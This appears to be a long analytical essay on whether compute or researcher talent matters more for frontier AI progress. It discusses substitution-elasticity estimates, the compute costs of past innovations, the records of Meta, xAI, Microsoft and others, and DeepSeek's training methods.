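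Giving compute and researchers equal weight probably exaggerates what researchers add. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts compute at 59 to 75 per cent of research spending. If a lab divides its budget well, the weight on compute equals compute's share of spending. With that weight at two-thirds, ten times as many researchers would raise output 3.2-fold if s is 2.58 and 1.4-fold if it is 0.5.

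### Two estimates that contradict each other

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at frontier labs. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. Assuming that each lab chose the cheapest mix of compute and staff, they fitted

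ln(research compute / staff) = constant + s × ln(wage / price of compute)

with a separate constant for each firm. When they counted compute in FLOP, s came out at 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like good substitutes.

They then measured compute by how many near-frontier experiments, each as large as the lab's biggest training runs, a lab could run with its research compute. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would be useless without more large experiments.

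The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of a FLOP halves while wages and staff numbers stay the same, and a lab uses four times as much research compute. Labour has become twice as expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher has risen fourfold, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.

If the lab's largest training run also became four times bigger, a near-frontier experiment would take four times the FLOP at half the price per FLOP, so it would cost twice as much as before. The lab would still run the same number of these experiments per researcher despite the higher cost, which implies an elasticity of zero. The two estimates therefore differ mainly because of an assumption about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

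The data are too limited to show which assumption is right. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wage figures come from job adverts and sites such as Glassdoor. The weakest figure is for research compute, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. They assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that it was a third of training compute at every lab in every year. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute in 2024 as on final training runs, though the two sources may classify unreleased models differently.

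A ratio that changed over time would affect the first estimate, though an error of the same size every year would not. The problem is worse for the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the estimate can reflect only how staff numbers moved with relative prices. That is little evidence of what labs would do with more or fewer experiments.

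The first estimate is fragile too. It dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs mild complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way. With data from 2020 onwards only, the estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

### Is the elasticity close to 1?

An older study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022), produced estimates of the elasticity that clustered tightly around 1. It used data on computer vision models published between 2012 and 2021, and estimated the skill of each model's authors from their publication records. A 1 per cent increase in skill went with about 0.3 per cent more progress, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 per cent for the same increase in compute. But most of these projects were much smaller than a frontier language model.

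Developers' budgets give some further support. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the share of labs' spending that went to staff would have fallen if the elasticity were well above 1 and risen if it were well below 1. Cottier and colleagues found little change in the staff share between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which fits an elasticity of about 1, although their estimates are rough and cover only a few models.

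Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues for a value between 0.83 and 1. Economists' estimates for other industries are often lower. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. With equal weights, that would mean unlimited researchers could speed up progress only about sixfold. Forethought considers a limit below tenfold implausible, because AI researchers can shrink their experiments or improve every layer of the software, whereas a washing machine factory has few comparable options. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is based partly on conversations with AI researchers.

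Forethought's better argument is that AI progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If progress had depended strictly on these experiments, it should have slowed, but it might still have been faster with more of them. In a LessWrong discussion of the post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, its author also accepted a reader's point that the ratio of researchers to compute has varied by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard limit.

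Labs such as Anthropic may also have been able to run more near-frontier experiments, since Anthropic's total compute kept growing in 2026 while most of its training runs stayed fairly small.

An elasticity slightly below 1 is therefore a reasonable but uncertain guess. If it is right, a lab can make up for a 1.5-fold disadvantage in compute with a larger research team, but realistically not a tenfold one, because it would need at least ten times as many equally good researchers, and probably far more.

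### How much compute did past innovations need?

Another approach is to look at individual discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. These are some of the figures, with the time the experiments would take on eight H100s at 40 per cent of top speed:

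| Innovation | Year | Compute for published experiments (FLOP) | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | about 2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | 1.05 × 10^23 | about a year |
| Multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while answering | 2024 | 1.56 × 10^23 | about 18 months |
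| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | nearly 4 years |

About half of the 36 innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Nine took almost no FLOP because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, and nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some of these still required a large cluster. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

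A small team can make discoveries that leading models later use. But Barnett classifies only seven of the 36 discoveries as academic work, which suggests that companies had advantages even when the experiments needed little compute. Those advantages could include skilled staff and experience with large training runs, as well as chips.

The published figures also leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing at scale. The entry for Chinchilla's scaling laws, for example, is too low to include the training of Chinchilla itself, which took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual rule. That run confirmed the result, and a small team would not have had the compute for it. But researchers with plenty of compute have little reason to use it sparingly, so some of the listed discoveries could probably have been made with less.

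Counting innovations equally creates another problem, because some matter far more than others. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the improvements that help most at large scale tend to be those that take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is an important exception. If the general pattern holds, small teams can find half the innovations but produce much less than half of the total gain.

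Small teams are also falling further behind. Among innovations that took significant compute to develop, the compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, according to Barnett. A lab with 1,000 H100s could do that much computation in a month, but a team with eight would need ten years.

### Testing the trade-off directly

The effects of researchers and compute are hard to separate using company records, since the same labs tend to have a lot of both. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and measuring how much each team improves the software. Random assignment would keep better teams from systematically getting more compute. The experiment would still have trouble showing whether the improvements work at frontier scale, because checking that takes a frontier-sized training run.

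In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose giving teams random amounts of both labour and compute. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and offer two cheaper versions. A lab could use AI agents in place of the extra human researchers, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

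The survey would be easy to run but hard to interpret. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers raises output by 47 per cent if the elasticity is 2.58, 41 per cent if it is 1 and 33 per cent if it is 0.5. A manager's guess is unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish these cases. It could reveal an elasticity close to zero, because the extra researchers would then add almost nothing. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the cases better, but few managers have experienced such a change.

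Neither paper reports results from any of these tests. The closest substitutes are small surveys of researchers' opinions. A comment on the LessWrong version of Josephson's post, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, uses survey answers gathered for AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress. It estimates that the speed of progress rises with compute to the power of 0.43 and with the number of workers to the power of 0.32. By these estimates, ten times the compute would speed up progress about 2.7-fold, and ten times the workers about 2.1-fold.

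In another survey, described by Forethought, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a lab would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. This supports the talent view, which is mainly about having better researchers. Whitfill and Wu's estimates, by contrast, treat all staff as equally good. Better researchers may also get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments, which hiring more people of ordinary ability would not achieve. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and no lab could hire only people as good as its best researcher.

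A lab can also turn compute into research labour by running more AI agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this use of compute separately from experiments. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, agents must take over more research tasks and also do more work with each unit of compute. Tadepalli estimates that the work done per unit of compute is the likelier bottleneck, though the data leave much uncertainty. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months (cited in Cunningham et al.). Agents and experiments compete for the same chips, so a lab must divide its compute between producing ideas and testing them, and a lab with few chips will do less of both.

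## Why did some of the best-funded developers fall behind?

Meta and xAI had more money for chips than almost any other developer, yet both spent most of 2025 and 2026 behind the leaders. People often cite them as proof that money cannot make up for missing talent. To judge that, one first has to know how much compute their researchers had. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2024, in H100-equivalents:

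| Developer | Median, end of 2024 | 90 per cent range | Growth during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | 3.8-fold |
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 276,000–485,000 | 4.5-fold |
| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | 4-fold |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | 5.7-fold |
| xAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | about 3-fold |

Meta's lab, Anthropic and xAI therefore appear to have entered 2025 with roughly equal compute, though the estimates have wide ranges. Of the three, only Anthropic went on to lead. It also added compute faster during the year, but some of that growth probably resulted from its success, since a developer whose models sell well can afford to rent more chips.

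### How much of Meta's compute went to its AI lab?

Meta appeared to have much more compute than the table suggests. It owned about 829,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, four times what Anthropic used. But only about 562,000 were running, because new chips take months to install, and Epoch AI guesses that Meta's AI lab had 45 per cent of the running chips. Meta used most of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements, which supports an advertising business worth more than $200 billion a year. In early 2025, Meta said most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business.

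By the end of 2025 the company owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents, and its lab used about 996,000, including some rented capacity. The lab's share is the least certain figure in the estimate, with a plausible range of 33 to 80 per cent. Some of the lab's compute is also used to serve users rather than for research.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta came close to the frontier in 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on 16,000 H100s. It built a cluster of 100,000 for the next generation. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one called Behemoth.

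Llama 4's reception was poor. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently and combines the results in an Intelligence Index, placed Llama 4 Maverick behind V3, an open model from DeepSeek, a much smaller lab. Neither Llama 4 model reasoned at length before answering, although OpenAI had released its first reasoning model seven months earlier. An experimental version of Maverick that Meta submitted to LMArena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers, came second, but the version that the public could download ranked far lower. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to the Llama family from users and on independent rankings.

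Meta never released Behemoth. It had described a model that used 288 billion parameters for each token, and training data of about 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that comes to

6 × 2.88 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 5 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Behemoth took only about 30 per cent more compute than training Llama 3.1 405B. Meta used 32,000 H100s, about a third of the number in its new cluster. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. It is also unlikely that Meta did the largest training run it could and found that scale no longer worked.

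The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed technical and organisational mistakes in July 2025. It said Meta used a shortcut for handling long texts that left the model with blind spots, and that during the training run the company changed both its source of web data and the way the model assigned tokens to its specialised parts. It also said that research groups competed over the project's direction and nobody settled the dispute. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different tests to get better results, and that Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he had left the company by then and had long disagreed with its emphasis on language models.

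These accounts describe bad decisions, which could come from a lack of skill or from poor management of skilled people. A general lack of talent is less likely because Meta had enough able people to train Llama 3.1 405B a year earlier. However, some of them may have left, and reasoning models had since changed what a developer needed to know.

### What Meta got for its money

Zuckerberg responded by rebuilding the organisation. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. APH Networks' *Meta Unveils New AI Model Developed by Costly, New Superintelligence Labs*, quoting CNET, describes a team of expensive leaders and developers from other AI companies. Zuckerberg promised them "by far the greatest compute per researcher."

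The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Outsiders could not download its weights (the trained parameters), a first among the Meta models Artificial Analysis had tested. Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Maverick had scored 18. The improvement was uneven, however. On a test of realistic office work that rates models by comparing their output, Muse Spark scored 1,427 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1,676. If these ratings work like chess ratings, GPT-5.4 would win about four comparisons in five.

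Meta said that Muse Spark could match its earlier model, Maverick, on key abilities with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Particle.news' *Meta Launches Muse Spark, a Proprietary Model From Superintelligence Labs*. This supports the view that better methods mattered. But a typical lab would also have needed much less compute after twelve months, since estimates of efficiency gains across the industry range from about three- to sixfold a year. Maverick was also a weak baseline. The new team probably improved faster than the industry average, but by much less than a factor of ten.

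Meta then released new versions every month or two. The table compares them with models from xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and with the highest score at the time:

| 2026 | Meta | SpaceXAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 51 (Muse Spark 1.1) | 54 (Grok 4.5) | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| September | 62 (Muse Spark 1.3) | 61 (Grok 4.6) | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| November | 44 (Muse Wonder) | – | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

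The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and the September scores from its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). In September, Meta's best model matched Claude Fable 5, which had been out since at least early July. A cheaper setting of Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 at $0.55 a task, while the OpenAI and SpaceXAI models with the same score cost about $0.95.

The gap between Muse Spark 1.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 grew from 4 points in September to 13 in November, but most of the change came from the test. Artificial Analysis had moved to a harder index with more long tasks in software and science. On the new index, Muse Spark's score fell from 62 to 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, and Fable's fell from 66 to 50, according to its *Claude Fable 5.1*. Either the old tests were too easy to separate the best models, or the new ones happen to suit Anthropic's models.

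Timing exaggerates the gap as well. Muse Wonder was 21 points behind Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released four weeks after it, but only 6 points behind Fable 5.1, which came out six weeks before it. Artificial Analysis also did not score Meta's stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, on the new index. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that Full scored 56 on an earlier version in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Epoch AI's index, however, ranked GPT-6 Astra first in September. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents the two models as state of the art for personal and professional agents, a claim that few independent results support.

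Meta was far behind in 2025, close to the leaders by September 2026, and some way behind again on the hardest tests in November. Money and new staff helped it recover quickly. But its compute had also grown fourfold in 2025, so it is not possible to tell from the recovery how much came from the researchers and how much from the chips.

### How close did xAI come?

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. It trained its second model, Grok 2, on 20,000 rented H100s, then very quickly built its own data centre, Colossus, in Tennessee. Fortune (2024) reports that the first 100,000 H100s took 122 days "from start to finish." Sacra's *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage* says xAI doubled that number in another 92 days, but Epoch AI estimates that the second 100,000 chips were not all running until February 2025, about five months after the first. A second site, Colossus 2, started up by October 2025 with 110,000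 newer chips.

xAI's approach worked for a while. Grok 3 took first place on LMArena in February 2025. When Grok 4 appeared that July, xAI was two years old. The model led the Artificial Analysis index of the time with 73 points, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from laboratories with much longer records, each had 70. Its lead lasted only weeks on most rankings, and Grok 4.20 was behind Muse Spark by April 2026.

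Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their top speed, that would be about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, several times what most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. This is one reason to suspect that xAI trained Grok 4 inefficiently, though Anthropic had an extra year of better methods to draw on.

xAI may also have got less work out of its chips. The Information reports that an internal memo put the company's model FLOPs utilisation at around 11 per cent, when it had about 500,000 Nvidia chips. This figure measures how much of the chips' theoretical speed goes into the model's own calculations. A researcher at a rival told the publication that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40 per cent, but called 11 per cent appallingly low. A fleet of 500,000 chips at 11 per cent does the same amount of work as

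500,000 × 0.11 / 0.40 = 137,500 chips at 40 per cent

The memo covered only a few weeks, and some kinds of work, such as RL, naturally leave chips waiting more than pretraining does.

A lab can waste compute by leaving chips idle, so that an hour of chip time produces few operations, or by using a poor training method, so that many operations produce a weak model. The evidence about Grok doesn't separate the two. If Grok 4's run had also reached only 11 per cent utilisation, it would have taken about 10^26 FLOP, and its training method would look three times better than the first estimate implies. The main fault would then be xAI's engineering of its cluster. This uncertainty may help explain why xAI ranked as the most efficient developer in the MIT regression while Epoch AI suspected the opposite.

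### Why SpaceXAI rents chips to its rivals

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026. That May, it agreed to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, and a smaller number to the startup Reflection AI for $150 million a month. Together these contracts are worth about $28 billion a year.

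Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* offers a technical explanation for the first deal. Colossus 1 contains several types of chip, which must keep exchanging results during a large training run, so the fast ones wait for the slow ones. The mix slows serving users less, because a company can split that work into many small jobs. The headline's claim that the site could not be used to train Grok is too strong, since xAI had trained earlier versions there. The mix of chips would explain why SpaceXAI preferred to keep the more uniform Colossus 2 for itself.

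A company should rent out chips when the rent is worth more to it than the progress its own researchers would make with them. The Anthropic deal therefore suggests that Anthropic could do more with those chips than SpaceXAI could. This does not show that SpaceXAI's researchers were bad, because Anthropic had paying customers it could not otherwise serve, and SpaceX was preparing to go public and had reason to want revenue. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue, which came from computing leases, Grok and its acquired coding company, Cursor, nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. At the full monthly rate, Anthropic's rent would be about half of that.

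Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own use in mid-2026, nearly as many as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Its models stayed within about 5 or 6 points of the best score from July to September. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of professional tax work, Grok 4.7 passed 5 per cent of attempts, compared with 4.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, 6 per cent for Muse Wonder and 10.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test has only 50 assignments, so the order of Grok, GPT-6 Astra and Muse Wonder means little.

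Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, several without publicly blaming anyone. Losing so many senior researchers is likely to slow a company down. But four of the six left after Grok 4's brief lead ended, so their departures may be a result of disappointing progress as well as a cause.

### Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. Owning chips has not been enough to put Microsoft or Amazon at the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six developers had a model that scored above 50 on the Intelligence Index in July 2026, and Microsoft, Amazon and Apple were not among them. But for most of this period, none of the three was trying to win with its own models the way Meta and xAI were.

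Microsoft relied on OpenAI, whose models it hosted and sold. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said in late 2025 that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had until recently barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes in unusual detail how the company later trained a reasoning model from scratch.

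MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 35 billion for each token. Microsoft trained it on 33.6 trillion tokens before RL, which by the usual rule takes about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The company used 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, or little more than one per cent of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, those chips would need only about ten days for this training. Microsoft did not distil from any other company's model, and it left AI-written text out of pretraining as far as it could. Its earlier Phi models had learned partly from OpenAI's, so MAI-Thinking-1 is better evidence of what Microsoft's own researchers can do.

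The report illustrates the skill involved. The team tested each change on a series of increasingly large models, starting at 365 million active parameters, and measured training time as well as operations (FLOP). One alternative design looked 3 per cent more efficient than the chosen one in FLOP, but the chosen design could reach the same loss in 18 per cent less time because it suited the hardware better. A team that measured only FLOP might have picked the slower design.

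Microsoft AI describes the resulting model as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of tests. It solved 97 per cent of the problems in a 2025 mathematics contest and 52.8 per cent of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. However, Sonnet 4.6 was a mid-range model, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had already beaten it in April. Microsoft chose the comparison, and it set out to match models of similar size. So a capable team with a small training run came close to a good model that was a few months old. This does not show how Microsoft would do with a run ten or fifty times larger.

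Amazon has its own Nova models, but its main role in frontier AI has been as an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its compute. By the end of 2025, Amazon had installed about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic at one site in Indiana. Epoch AI counts these as 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about two-fifths of all Anthropic's compute. Amazon also sells access to Claude and keeps a share of the revenue, so it earns money from a leading model without having to train one. Nova's weaker standing is therefore weak evidence of what Amazon could achieve if it kept those chips for its own researchers.

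Apple tried to build the AI it needed but ran late. In March 2025 it postponed an improved version of its assistant, Siri, and in January 2026 it announced that Google's Gemini models would support the next version. Apple had far less AI compute than the five large owners and also lost senior researchers to Meta, so it is unclear whether a shortage of chips or of people held it back. Either way, buying a model may have been sensible for a company that makes its money from devices.

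### Does money fail without talent?

Only Meta and xAI are real tests of the claim that money fails without talent, and they give it limited support. Llama 4 is the best example, because Meta had slightly more compute than Anthropic but produced much weaker models, which shows that chips on this scale do not guarantee a good result. Yet Meta also used money to hire people from its rivals, and within about fifteen months it had a model close to the best. This record suggests that a rich firm can buy much of the talent it lacks, although it loses a year or more and may still struggle to take the lead.

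Looking only at rich firms that disappointed can also make compute seem less important than it is. Thousands of able researchers work for organisations with a few hundred chips, and none of these organisations has trained a model that ranks with Grok 4 or Muse Spark 1.3. Their failure to lead the frontier gets little attention because nobody expected them to lead it. Meta and xAI look like failures only beside two or three rivals, and they did very well compared with all other developers. xAI could hardly have reached the top of a ranking within two years without Colossus.

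The usual explanations also deserve some suspicion, because people chose them after they knew the results. Sacra saw xAI's speed in building Colossus as an advantage that would let it train larger models and improve them faster. Tom's Hardware later blamed the mixture of chips in the same data centre for xAI's inability to use it properly. Both may be right, since a company that installs whatever chips it can get will start sooner and may have more trouble later. But an observer in early 2025 could not have told from the data centre alone whether xAI would lead or fall behind. Critics of Meta could likewise blame its large budget and open models for its failure in 2025, though many had credited both for Llama's success a year earlier.

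## What have teams with less compute achieved?

DeepSeek is the example people cite most often against the view that compute decides who leads. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up the lab in 2023. At the end of 2024 the lab released DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the best American ones, trained on 2,048 chips. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model about as good as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so outsiders can trace how it reduced the compute it needed.

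### How DeepSeek-V3 saved memory and compute

A transformer compares each new token in a text with all the earlier ones. To avoid repeating calculations, it keeps two lists of numbers for every earlier token, the keys and the values. This store grows with the text and soon fills a chip's memory.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores one much shorter list, c, and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed:

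c = W₁ × h

keys = W₂ × c, values = W₃ × c

Here h is the model's internal description of the token, with 7,168 numbers, and the model learns the three matrices W during training. The short list has 512 numbers, and another 64 record the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the store takes

(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 70 kilobytes per token

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes of memory per token. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 66 gigabytes, most of the memory on an H100. DeepSeek-V3, which uses latent attention, needs 9 gigabytes for the same text, so DeepSeek can serve more users with each chip. However, latent attention does little to make pretraining cheaper.

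DeepSeek-V3's largest saving in training compute came from its mixture-of-experts design. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one that processes every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and selects the eight with the highest scores, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token.

Such models train badly if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a small adjustment that affects only the router's choice, and after every training step it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5 per cent, although a general knowledge score fell by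 about a point.

DeepSeek also did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. An 8-bit format covers such a narrow range that one extreme value can spoil the precision of all the others, so DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups. Its chips also added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of up to nearly 2 per cent in one test, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to a more precise format after every 128 products. In trials on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

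DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. A mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between chips, so DeepSeek limited each token to four machines and set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processors to move data. The published figures imply that each chip did about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly a third of its top 16-bit speed. That rate is ordinary, so much of this engineering made up for the slower links, which American labs did not have to work around.

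### How much less compute did it take?

The usual rule gives the training compute of both models. The parameters and tokens come from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 therefore used 11 to 12 times less compute. Zhao and colleagues did a fuller count, which includes the compute used to compare tokens with each other, and found a difference of about tenfold. Nearly all of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3 using fewer parameters per token, since the two models were trained on almost the same amount of text.

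DeepSeek tested both models before any later training, with these results:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| Predicting held-out text, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 |

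Llama was slightly better at predicting text and clearly better at reading comprehension, while DeepSeek-V3 was well ahead in mathematics and code. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text, so the scores partly reflect that choice. Even so, DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama, a very large model, overall with less than a tenth of the compute.

Llama is a flattering comparison, though. Meta knew about mixtures of experts but chose a conventional design because its training was less likely to go wrong. Epoch AI suggests that larger runs generally encourage such caution because a failed gamble costs more. Llama 3.1 was also five months older. If algorithmic efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, five months accounts for a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

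In ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview from July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times the compute of the best foreign ones for the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training and another factor of two to data. He also put Llama's design two generations behind the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 may have closed the fourfold gap five months later, but a tenfold advantage over Llama does not imply the same advantage over OpenAI or Anthropic. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

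### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek calculated the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours the run took by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. DeepSeek wrote that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on design, methods and data, but many people still took it for the cost of creating the model. The figure also leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the cost of training an early R1-series model from which DeepSeek-V3 learned some of its reasoning.

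At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, final training runs took between 10 and 23 per cent of research and development compute. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent about $24 million to $56 million on compute to develop the model. That is still small, but developing a model this way takes many more than 2,048 chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed in late 2024 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 384,000 H100s at the end of that year, nearly eight times as many.

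### The training method behind R1

OpenAI had shown with o1 that RL could teach a model to reason at length, but it kept the method secret. DeepSeek used its own algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The standard method at the time trained a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well each answer would turn out. GRPO does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of the group:

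advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model gives 16 answers and 4 are correct. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, but limits how far one update can move the model. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the group provides no training signal. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a later variant that drops such groups.

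DeepSeek first applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3 without showing it worked examples of reasoning. Simple programs checked its answers to mathematics and coding problems. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and its answers grew much longer. The answers were also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added some readable examples and further rounds of training for R1.

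All of this took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. That is about 5 per cent of what DeepSeek-V3 needed, and again excludes the experiments. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME and o1 scored 79.2, but o1 did better on graduate-level science questions, scoring 75.7 per cent to R1's 71.5. DeepSeek had made it much cheaper to reach the previous month's frontier, but had not advanced it.

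### What Liang says held DeepSeek back

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the American ban on shipments of advanced chips. He thought China as a whole also had plenty of capital, but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to innovate. His own staff were not famous, and most were recent graduates or doctoral students. Nobody on the team behind the previous model, DeepSeek-V2, had come back from abroad. Latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, and a team then spent months making it work. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

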